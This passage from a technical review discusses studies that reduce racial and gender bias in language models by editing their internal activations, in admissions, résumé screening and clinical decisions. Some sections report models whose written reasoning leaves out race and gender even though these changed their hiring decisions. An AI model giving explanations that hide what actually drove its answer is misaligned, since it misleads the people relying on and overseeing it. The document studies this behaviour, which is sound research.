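The subspaces are large, with 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA. LEACE, by comparison, removed a single dimension to hide gender in biographies. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better but needed more training examples.

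"Race subspace" may also be too specific a name. Each training pair swaps a whole name, and the lists contain men's and women's names, so replacing Susan with Jamal changes gender as well as race. The search captures whatever in a name affects the decision. This could help reduce bias, but it makes the experiment less informative about how the models represent race.

### Averaging the subspace or projecting it out

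Nguyen and Tan compared two ways of neutralising the subspace. Race averaging replaces the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races. Race projection sets that part to zero. If the first number in the toy example averaged 3, averaging would turn (5, 2, 7) into (3, 2, 7) and projection would turn it into (0, 2, 7). Projection is zero ablation in many directions at once, while averaging resembles affine concept editing.

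| Gemma, task and edit | BiasScore | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
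| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging reduced Gemma's score by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. The acceptance rate rose by 5.0 and 2.3 points respectively, far less than the instructions changed it. Projection reduced the score by 81% in admissions but made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. Projecting out 500 random dimensions made it reject everyone in both tasks, so setting about a quarter of an activation's dimensions to zero can disable the model regardless of what they represent.

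Random projection is a fair comparison for race projection but not for averaging, which changes activations much less. Averaging a random subspace of the same size would be a closer comparison, but Nguyen and Tan did not try it. They did replace the entire activation with an average over applicants, which reduced Gemma's score only to 11.94 in admissions and raised it to 29.30 in hiring. The choice of subspace therefore seems to matter.

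The edit did not remove all the influence of names. In admissions, Gemma accepted White applicants 12.25 percentage points more often than Black applicants before averaging, and 5.25 points less often after it. If names no longer affected the answer, all four acceptance rates would be equal. Attention may have reintroduced information about the name after the edit, and the part of the activation outside the subspace may also contain some.

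In admissions, the gap between Asian and White applicants reversed more clearly with LLaMA. The model accepted 56% of Asian applicants and 50.5% of White applicants before averaging, and 50% and 56% afterwards. The largest gap between groups grew slightly, from 5.5 to 6 points, even though fewer profiles received unequal treatment. Averaging lowered LLaMA's BiasScore by 32.5%, from 14.20 to 9.58, and raised the acceptance rate by only one point.

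In hiring, averaging made LLaMA more biased. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 19.75%, the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%, and the BiasScore rose from 26.79 to 37.84. Before averaging, the subspace may have been outweighing other information in the activation that favoured White names. Nguyen and Tan attribute LLaMA's poorer results to a weaker representation of race.

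### Moving Gemma's subspace to another setting

An edit would be much more useful if researchers could find the subspace once and reuse it for every decision. Nguyen and Tan tested this by switching between admissions and hiring, between a description in running text and a bulleted list, and between names alone and a prompt that also stated the applicant's race. The table shows the results for race averaging in Gemma at layer 11.

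| Setting that supplied the subspace | Setting of the edit | BiasScore, before and after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 points |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 → 8.32 | +0.4 |
| Running text | Bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Bulleted list | Running text | 10.94 → 6.44 | +2.1 |
| Names alone | Race stated | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 |
| Race stated | Names alone | 12.04 → 4.41 | +12.4 |

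The admissions subspace worked well in hiring. Gemma's acceptance rates across groups ranged from 60.75% to 70.5% before the edit and from 69% to 70.75% after it. However, projecting out a random subspace lowered the score almost as far, to 3.95 compared with 2.67, and raised acceptance by 5.7 points. The acceptance rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that each comes from 400 profiles. At that sample size, the difference between the two scores is only ten to twelve unequally treated profiles. The result is therefore weak evidence that the admissions edit worked in hiring by removing race.

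The edit failed when the subspace was found using running text but the applicant's details were in a list. It reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%, which explains the low BiasScore. The subspace found using lists did work on running text, and Nguyen and Tan have no explanation for the difference.

Gemma accepted White applicants most often when only the name signalled race, but when the prompt stated race, it accepted 18.75% of White applicants and at least 57% of every other group. Averaging the race subspace raised the acceptance rate for White applicants to 68.75%. However, replacing the entire activation with an average lowered the BiasScore about as much, to 5.05, so Nguyen and Tan don't count this as successful transfer of the race subspace.

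LLaMA's subspace from admissions transferred even less well to hiring, where it made the model hire every applicant. When the prompt stated race, the score fell only from 12.61 to 10.84. This result is weak evidence because the acceptance rates reported for that test are identical to those from the test with names alone, which suggests an error.

A weak subspace may partly explain LLaMA's problem. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors that worked well on one prompt template usually worked nearly as well on others, and most failures came from vectors that were weak even on their own template. This pattern fits LLaMA but not Gemma's failure on bulleted lists, because Gemma's admissions subspace was strong in its original setting.

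### Steering a model that reads tables

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, report more consistent transfer. Their model, TabPFN v2, is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. It has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each activation consists of 192 numbers.

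One task was to predict urinary tract infections from the records of children under two. The other was to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend within two years, using COMPAS, a dataset often used in fairness research. Race was a column with two values, Black or non-Black in the medical data and African-American or other in COMPAS. Anderson and colleagues measured unfairness as the average change in the predicted probability when they changed a person's recorded race.

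To choose a layer, they disabled each one in turn and measured how much the unfairness fell. Disabling layer 10 reduced it the most, but only by 1.6%, which is weak evidence that racial bias arises mainly there.

They then subtracted the layer's activations for the changed records from those for the original records to get a steering vector, which they scaled to a length of 75 and added to the activations. They changed the records in two ways. A race flip changed only the race column. In the other method, the language model Llama 3 8B also changed any details it classified as affected by race. The researchers then discarded records that were inconsistent with a causal structure estimated from the data, keeping 271 of 398 medical records and 2,853 of 3,696 COMPAS records.

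| Data for the vector | Changed records | Tested on | Unfairness, points | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | Race flip | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infections | Race flip | Reoffending | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending | Race flip | Reoffending | +16.5 | −2.5* |
| Reoffending | Race flip | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0* |
| Infections | Language model | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
| Infections | Language model | Reoffending | −1.8 | −2.0 |
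| Reoffending | Language model | Reoffending | −4.6 | −0.6* |
| Reoffending | Language model | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |

An asterisk marks a change in accuracy that was not statistically significant. Unfairness fell significantly in seven of the eight combinations, including all four in which the vector came from the other dataset. The exception was a vector from the COMPAS data tested on the same data. In that case, unfairness fell modestly up to a steering strength of about 40, then rose.

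Race flips produced larger reductions but usually lowered accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing race alone can create unrealistic records, so part of the vector reflects how unusual those records are rather than race. This is plausible, but the two methods also differed in sample size and filtering. With only 271 medical pairs, unchanged accuracy means that steering pushed no prediction across the threshold, though it may still have shifted the underlying scores.

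### Why transfer looked easier in the tables

Steering moves both groups equally, so any reduction in unfairness must come from how later computation responds. In TabPFN, normalisation could cause this reduction without any specific connection to race. Normalising 192 numbers typically gives an activation a length of about 14, so a steering vector of length 75 is more than five times as long. When the next layer normalises the sum, it shrinks everything to about a fifth of its size, including the differences between people. Two activations that were 2 apart would end up about 0.4 apart.

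If this is what happened, steering would have made the predictions less sensitive to fever or previous offences as well as to race. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this, but Anderson and colleagues did not include that control. It matters because Nguyen and Tan's random projection achieved much of the improvement in Gemma's hiring decisions.

The two studies also judged success differently. Race averaging lowered Gemma's BiasScore in all six transfers, but Nguyen and Tan judged the results less favorably than the scores alone would suggest, because some of the edits greatly changed the acceptance rate or did no better than a cruder edit.

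The studies also tested different kinds of transfer. Both of Anderson and colleagues' datasets recorded race as a two-valued column, so their study did not test transfer to a new prompt layout or from names to stated race. Their test most resembles the move from admissions to hiring, where both prompts used running text and signalled race through names, and Gemma's subspace transferred there too.

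TabPFN also probably lacks a general representation of race. It learned from synthetic datasets and processes columns as numbers, so it has no obvious way to identify which column records race. A vector that works on both datasets may represent something more general, such as a change in a predictive column.

The size of the edit may also matter. Specifying 500 directions in Gemma's activations takes about a million numbers, and Nguyen and Tan fitted them to roughly 2,000 pairs from one kind of prompt. The subspace could easily have captured details specific to that kind of prompt. A single vector can capture much less of this detail, especially if it comes from varied text.

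Cyberey and colleagues found some support for this in language models. They took gender directions from sentences about stereotypes and race directions from texts in two American dialects, then used them to steer four kinds of decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards "female" lowered the predicted risk of bad credit by about 5 points. Stating the applicant's gender changed it by less than 1 point, but strongly feminine and masculine names produced a difference of about 4 points. Steering with a direction learned from unrelated sentences therefore had an effect on loan decisions similar in size to that of names.

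The race directions were less reliable. In a criminal trial task, steering towards "Black" made all four models convict more often, but stating that the speaker was Black made them convict 6–15 points less often. Gemma's decisions also reversed when the prompt stated race. An edit designed for race inferred from names or dialect may therefore be wrong for applications that state race openly. Cyberey and colleagues measured bias without trying to remove it, but Karvonen and Marks reduced bias on real résumés with directions taken from simple synthetic prompts.

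## Affine editing in résumé screening with company details

Nguyen and Tan's race subspace had hundreds of directions, and it often failed when the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks tried a much smaller edit, with one direction for race and one for gender. They computed both directions from short synthetic prompts and applied them to real résumés, and the edit nearly closed the name-swap gaps in four open models. They also showed that a model can look fair in a simple test but become biased once the prompt includes details about the employer.

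### Adding the employer to the prompt

The test used 120 real résumés from IT workers, part of the collection that Veldanda and colleagues had used, although most runs left out nine very long ones. Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman, then asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

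- a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a longer warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups
- three paragraphs on fairness, which warn that a model may consistently favour one group even with good intentions

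The simple prompt contained no company details. The realistic version added the company's name, text about its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes the job's location. The table gives the name-swap gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, when the company was Meta and the model answered only Yes or No. Positive figures mean the model favoured Black or female candidates.

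| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |

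In the simple version, the gaps were close to zero, except that GPT-4o favoured women. With Meta's company details, the race gap reached almost 12 points, and every average gap favoured Black or female candidates.

The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points with the warning from Tamkin and colleagues, 14.9 points with the request to check for hidden assumptions, and still 13 points with the instruction that warned specifically about favouring one group.

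The instructions did not prevent the gaps, but they may have reduced them. These results can't settle that, because every prompt included an instruction. In an online discussion of the study, one reader suggested that such instructions might encourage models to favour minority groups. The request to check requirements that could exclude protected groups might well do so. But the simple version used the same instructions and showed almost no gap, so they can't be the whole cause.

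### Why company details matter

Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, such as "people from all backgrounds", and Karvonen and Marks suspected that this caused the gaps. When they deleted that language and retested the three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates for a job at Palantir in Texas, but this is weaker evidence against that explanation because Palantir's text also asks for people with a wide range of backgrounds.

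Another reader in the discussion suggested that a model imitates the decisions it predicts a large technology company's screening system would make. One of the study's authors found this plausible but pointed out that it doesn't explain the effect of a strict hiring standard. Some prompts told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and that instruction alone could raise a gap from about 2 points to about 10.

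The share of candidates a model accepts may explain part of both effects. Suppose a model scores each résumé and adds a small bonus for certain names. The bonus changes a decision only if the score is just below the threshold. The same bonus would produce a two-point gap in acceptance rates if a lenient threshold had two in every hundred candidates just below it, and a twelve-point gap if a stricter threshold had twelve.

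The open models fit this pattern. They accepted 86–95% of candidates in the simple version. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted 40% and Gemma-3 12B 54%, and these two had by far the largest race gaps. The other two still accepted about 80% or more.

If this is right, the simple test doesn't show that a model ignores race. An exploratory analysis by Karvonen and Marks also suggests this. They estimated which SAE features most affected each model's answers. Models with more race and gender features among these features tended to show larger gaps in realistic prompts. But they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, so they drew no firm conclusion. The method also didn't reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

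The acceptance rate can't be the only cause, however. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose only from 75% in the simple version to 80% when it had Meta's details and wrote out its reasoning, but its race gap rose from 1.1 to 3.8 points.

### Explanations that leave out race and gender

Asking for reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap in the commercial models, but adding the top-10% rule increased it again.

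| Model | Meta, Yes or No only | Meta, reasoning first | Meta, reasoning first, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

In the Claude row, the first figure is for Claude 4 Sonnet and the other two are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule.

GPT-4o kept more than half of its race gap when it reasoned first, so Karvonen and Marks's conclusion that reasoning eliminated the bias until the hiring standard became stricter fits Gemini well but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap rose only slightly under the top-10% rule, but its overall acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20%, so each point of the gap meant a larger relative difference. With one of the instructions, the gap was only about six points, but GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3%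 of white candidates, making Black candidates twice as likely to get an interview.

None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. The researchers searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. But the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, so the models had little room to mention everything that affected the answer.

The researchers therefore tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer built-in reasoning and a less strict standard, under which it accepted 39% of candidates. It recommended Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either in these cases.

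Some of these 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but a gap of 10–11 points is too large to be only chance. The reasoning must therefore have left out something that affected some of the decisions. In the example of Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, the model decided that her experience outweighed doubts about a military background and the résumé's format, but it rejected him partly because of the same doubts.

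Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning reveals more about how a model reached its answer when the task requires such reasoning, as a difficult calculation does. A model can judge a résumé without writing out any reasoning and then produce a plausible justification.

Other models do mention race. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés with a more automated method. A language model proposed attributes that might affect decisions, and the researchers then compared decisions on versions of each résumé with the attribute strengthened or removed. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the tested model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

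By this standard, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for candidates with Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3–5 points, smaller than in the earlier audit, perhaps because all the models wrote out their reasoning. But in one version of the race test, six of the seven models cited race too often for a preference to count as unmentioned.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics most openly. It cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The software that checked for these citations sometimes counted a passing mention as a reason, and Grok often mentioned a person's background only to dismiss it. Even so, at least for some models, reading the reasoning can reveal that the model detected race, though finding no mention of race doesn't show that it had no effect.

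### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether models infer race from details that ordinary anonymisation leaves in place. They removed the candidates' personal details and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled Black candidates, while Georgetown University and Emory University signalled white ones. The colleges were paired by city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta, and had broadly similar academic standing.

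With Meta's details in the prompt, all four open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse by 2.3 to 7.6 points. Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The edit provides stronger evidence, since it removed most of the gap using race directions from unrelated texts.

### How affine concept editing works

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduced affine concept editing (ACE) to control whether a model refuses a request. Zero ablation treats zero as the absence of a concept, but typical activations are often far from zero, even in texts unrelated to the concept. In RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, zero ablation made the model produce strings of numbers and word fragments. ACE instead moved the activations to a realistic value, and the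 model's writing stayed coherent.

The method of Marshall and colleagues can move the component along a direction to the average of either group, or to any point between them. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint. They built the edit separately for every layer:

1. Run the model on synthetic scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, and average the activations over all tokens for each group, such as prompts about white people and prompts about Black people.
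2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that number across activations, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Scale the result to a length of one, which gives the demographic direction *u*.
4. Calculate each group's average component along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
5. When the model reads a résumé, move every token's component along *u* to *b*.

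They did this for both race and gender, so the full edit is:

*v*′ = *v* − the sum, over race and gender, of [(*v*·*u*) − *b*]*u*

For a single attribute with *v* = (3, 4), *u* = (1, 0) and *b* = 2, the component of *v* along *u* is 3, which is 1 above the midpoint *b*. The edit subtracts 1 × (1, 0) and gives *v*′ = (2, 4). Zero ablation would give (0, 4).

Affine editing and zero ablation differ much more when activations are far from zero. If the two groups average 101 and 99 along *u*, affine editing moves both averages to 100, a change of only 1, whereas zero ablation changes them by about 100. This may be why zero ablation worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks note that activations in the Gemma-3 models are exceptionally large.

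Step 2 stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. Suppose the group averages differ by (4, 4), but the first number has a standard deviation of 4 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (1, 4), so the direction depends mostly on the second number, where the difference is large relative to the usual variation. This adjustment helped preserve the general ability of the Gemma-3 models.

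Because of the adjustment, the edit also leaves the group averages unequal. In this example, *u* is (1, 4) divided by √17. Moving everyone to the same point along *u* leaves the averages different by about (2.8, −0.7). A linear classifier could still use that difference to identify the group, so the edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. Karvonen and Marks judge the edit by whether it changes decisions and don't aim for complete erasure.

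### When the race and gender directions overlap

The formula moves both components exactly to their midpoints only if the race and gender directions are at right angles. Let *u* be the race direction, *w* the gender direction and *c* = *u*·*w* the cosine of the angle between them. Let *R* be how far an activation is from the race midpoint and *G* how far it is from the gender midpoint. The edit gives:

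*v*′ = *v* − *Ru* − *Gw*

The race component after the edit is then:

*v*′·*u* = (*v*·*u*) − *R* − *cG* = *b* − *cG*

The race component therefore differs from its midpoint *b* by *c* times the gender correction. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and activations are 3 above the gender midpoint for a man's résumé and 3 below it for a woman's. After the edit, the race component is 0.6 below its midpoint for the man and 0.6 above it for the woman, so the race direction now carries some information about gender.

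Solving for both corrections together avoids the error. The edit should subtract (*R* − *cG*)/(1 − *c*²) times *u* and (*G* − *cR*)/(1 − *c*²) times *w*, which moves both components to their midpoints.

Repeating the original edit at every layer probably reduces the problem. If the activation and both directions stayed the same between layers, a second edit would change the error in the race component from −*cG* to *c*²*R*. With *c* = 0.2 and *R* = 2, that is only 0.08. Real layers change the activation between edits, so the error could be larger. A large overlap would still be worth correcting, especially when an edit covers several attributes.

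### How much of the gap the edit removed

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit in three realistic settings: Meta's details with names, Meta's details with college affiliations, and General Motors' details with the top-10% rule. The table shows the average race gap in percentage points before and after the edit. A positive gap again means Black candidates were favoured.

| Model | Meta, names | Meta, colleges | General Motors, top 10% |
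|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The largest was Mistral's gender gap with Meta's company details, which fell from 6.8 points to 2.4.

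These limits apply to averages over the four instructions, and the gap with a single instruction could be larger. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points when asked to check for hidden assumptions. In the college test, the same model favoured candidates from Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points when given the warning from Tamkin and colleagues. An employer would normally use only one prompt, so the average may understate the gap its applicants face. But each group has only about 222 decisions per instruction, so gaps of a few points could partly reflect chance.

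The transfer from synthetic scenarios to real résumés is still impressive. The scenarios covered many kinds of decision, and none contained the companies' text. The edit also worked when a college, rather than a name, signaled race, whereas Nguyen and Tan's edit often failed after smaller changes to the prompt. Several differences could explain this. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer and token, and did not fit the directions to decisions on one kind of prompt. The two studies don't show which difference mattered most.

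The study did not include a control that edited random directions. Editing two random directions out of thousands would probably not close every gap, but the control would show how much the result depends on the directions that represent race and gender.

### Fairer answers can still be different answers

In the simple setting, where the models were nearly unbiased, the edit changed overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, some of the changes were much larger. These are the percentages of white and Black candidates that each model accepted with Meta's details:

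| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 |

In Mistral, the edit lowered the acceptance rate for Black candidates by almost 13 points and hardly changed the rate for white candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both rates, and the rate for white candidates after the edit was higher than the rate for Black candidates before it. Overall acceptance rose by 13.5 points. In the General Motors test, the same model's acceptance rate rose from 59% to 74%, even though the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10%.

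Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to correcting bias. That can't explain the results for Gemma-3 12B, because closing the gap did not require accepting more Black candidates as well. The edit probably changed how the model judged résumés in general.

The résumés have no correct answers, so the change in leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. Comparing the edited model's answers with the original model's answers to fully anonymised résumés, as Christian and Mazor did for instructions, would show whether the edit did more than remove race and gender.

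To measure general ability, the researchers used MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Points lost | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

Most of these losses are small, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so a good score doesn't show that a model still judges work experience sensibly. Mistral lost the least on MMLU, yet its overall acceptance rate with Meta's details fell by 6.8 points.

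### When reducing one bias makes another worse

Race and gender gaps don't measure an edit's effect on other biases. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, studied this problem in ten models with one to seven billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they used one of four techniques to reduce bias about race, gender, religion or profession, then tested the model for all four kinds of bias.

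They used StereoSet, a dataset in which a model chooses how to continue a sentence. One continuation is stereotypical, one contradicts the stereotype and one is irrelevant. The overall score combines fairness with coherence:

score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

*L* is the percentage of cases in which the model gives at least one of the meaningful continuations a higher probability than the irrelevant one. *S* is the percentage in which it gives the stereotypical continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72.

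The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests. But a lower score doesn't always mean more bias. If an edit brought *S* from 60 to the ideal 50 but reduced *L* from 90 to 70, the score would fall from 72 to 70 even though the preference for stereotypes had disappeared. Chand and colleagues also looked at *S* alone, and often found that a reduction in one kind of stereotype came with an increase in another.

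The study's methods differ from ACE in ways that could matter. Two of them removed a bias direction by zero ablation, one at the next-to-last layer and the other at the last five. These reduced the targeted stereotype in 35% and 42.5% of experiments, compared with 45% for instructions. By the last few layers, a stereotype may already have affected much of the model's answer. Karvonen and Marks edited all the layers, and their models were larger. The study is therefore weak evidence that their edit would worsen another bias, but it is a good reason to check. The models' penalty for disabled candidates, for example, could stay the same or grow.

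*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested ACE and four other methods on three models with two to eight billion parameters. In the bias tests, models answered stereotype questions and said whether they agreed with toxic statements about demographic groups. Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising accuracy from 80% to 83% counts as 15%. ACE was among the better methods for bias, but no method reached 20%.

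Reasoning ability changed by less than 2% on average, which is consistent with the small MMLU losses in three of the four résumé models. Other effects were harder to predict. Reducing bias changed how often two of the models made things up. In one version of the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, answers to the stereotype questions improved but answers about toxic statements got worse. Siu and colleagues built their directions from examples of the behaviour they wanted to change and applied ACE at a single layer, so the effects on a résumé screener could differ.

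Comparisons with prompting have also been less favourable to internal methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma-2 models. Any activation-steering method that produced a requested concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. These generally grew with steering strength.

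That experiment tested how well methods add a concept to the model's writing, which prompting does well. The résumé edit has to stop a concept from affecting a decision, and anti-bias prompts had already failed at that. It also has no strength setting that could be set too high, because the midpoint determines how far each activation moves. Still, the methods in Yang and colleagues' results ranked differently on different measures, which shows that a method needs more than one test of side effects.

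### What later studies confirm

Several later experiments support the audit's findings, though they didn't repeat the edit. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same preferences for women and for Black-sounding names using the same résumés. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, every gender or race effect they found that the models didn't mention favoured women or minority applicants.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in a Japanese corporate setting. The preference appeared in all five models, in both finance and healthcare, and persisted when the prompt told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant demographic differences in their hiring test, so the gap isn't universal, but testing a model with one kind of prompt is not enough to declare it fair.

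Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o could apply it to their own models, but the study doesn't show how well it would work there. It also covers only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. An attribute with more than two values would need several directions, and overlaps between those directions would matter more.

Unlike a real job opening, the prompts also contained a lot about the company's culture but very little about the job. One of the authors agreed when a reader raised this in the online discussion. The résumés covered a wide range of skills and seniority, so most candidates would not have suited any one job. A detailed job description might reduce the gap by giving the model better grounds for its decision, or increase it by making the standard stricter.

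Another reader asked whether further training would work as well as the edit. The authors had not tested this, but one of them replied that the synthetic scenarios would be poor training material because the models already answered them without bias. The author added that training would need examples in which the bias appears, and that the result might not carry over to other prompts. These predictions are reasonable, but the study's claim is only that the edit is more robust than instructions.

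Anonymising résumés is another, much simpler alternative. In the Japanese study, names carried most of the information about gender, so removing them might eliminate most of the bias without access to the model's activations. The college test is a better argument for the edit, because the edit reduced the racial gap without deleting the college from the résumé.

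## Race features in clinical decisions, where switching them off changed little

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found that switching off a model's race features hardly changed the racial gap in its clinical decisions, while telling it not to make assumptions based on race usually reduced the gap. This is nearly the reverse of what Karvonen and Marks found in résumé screening, where an internal edit closed gaps that remained after instructions. Ahsan and Wallace tested Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and edited SAE features rather than a demographic direction.

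### Finding race in discharge notes

The notes came from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records, and were about patients who had described themselves as Black or white. The researchers converted Gemma's activations at a middle layer into SAE features, then trained a sparse linear probe to predict each patient's race from them. A sparse probe relies on only a few of its inputs, so a person has only a short list of features to read.

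Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe mostly had to use other clues. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African American". The rest of the top five had no obvious link to race. They included features for medication interactions and age-related conditions such as dementia in the 2B model, and for family relationships and dosages in the 9B model. These features may predict race because illnesses, or doctors' ways of describing them, differ between the two groups of patients.

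The "African American" feature also responded to words about cocaine, gunshots and incarceration. Either the model associates these concepts with Black people, or the SAE merged them into one feature by chance. Chance is less likely because a similar feature appears in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with its own SAE. The passages that most activated that feature included one about a patient's imprisoned son and one about a patient who had been jailed for armed robbery. The researchers found no equivalent feature for white patients at the middle layer. The candidates responded to any use of the word "white", including "white blood cell".

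When the researchers strengthened the "African American" feature, Gemma predicted a higher risk that a patient would become belligerent, but never mentioned race in its explanations. As with other steering results, this increase doesn't show that the feature affects predictions at its normal strength. The feature also represents cocaine and prison, so strengthening it may have raised the predicted risk partly by suggesting drug use or a criminal record.

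### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace first tested ablation by prompting the models to write a short case description for a given condition, including the patient's race. For cocaine abuse, 88% of the invented patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics reduced that share to 64%, and ablating the race feature reduced it to 46%.

The researchers then tested the model on clinical decisions. In three tasks, they gave it a summary of a real hospital stay and asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) or uterine fibroids. They made two versions of each summary by adding the patient's race, for example changing "y/o M" to "y/o African-American M". The other tasks used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. One describes a man who still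 needs a painkiller every six hours, five days after back surgery. The patient's name in these cases could also signal race.

To measure the effect of race, the researchers used logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities:

- logit difference = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"
- race gap = logit difference for the Black patient − logit difference for the white patient

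The logit difference is the log odds of "Yes" against "No". If a white patient has a 50% chance of a "Yes", a race gap of 0.51 means an otherwise identical Black patient has about a 62% chance.

| Task | Model | Race gap before any edit | Change in logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
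| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
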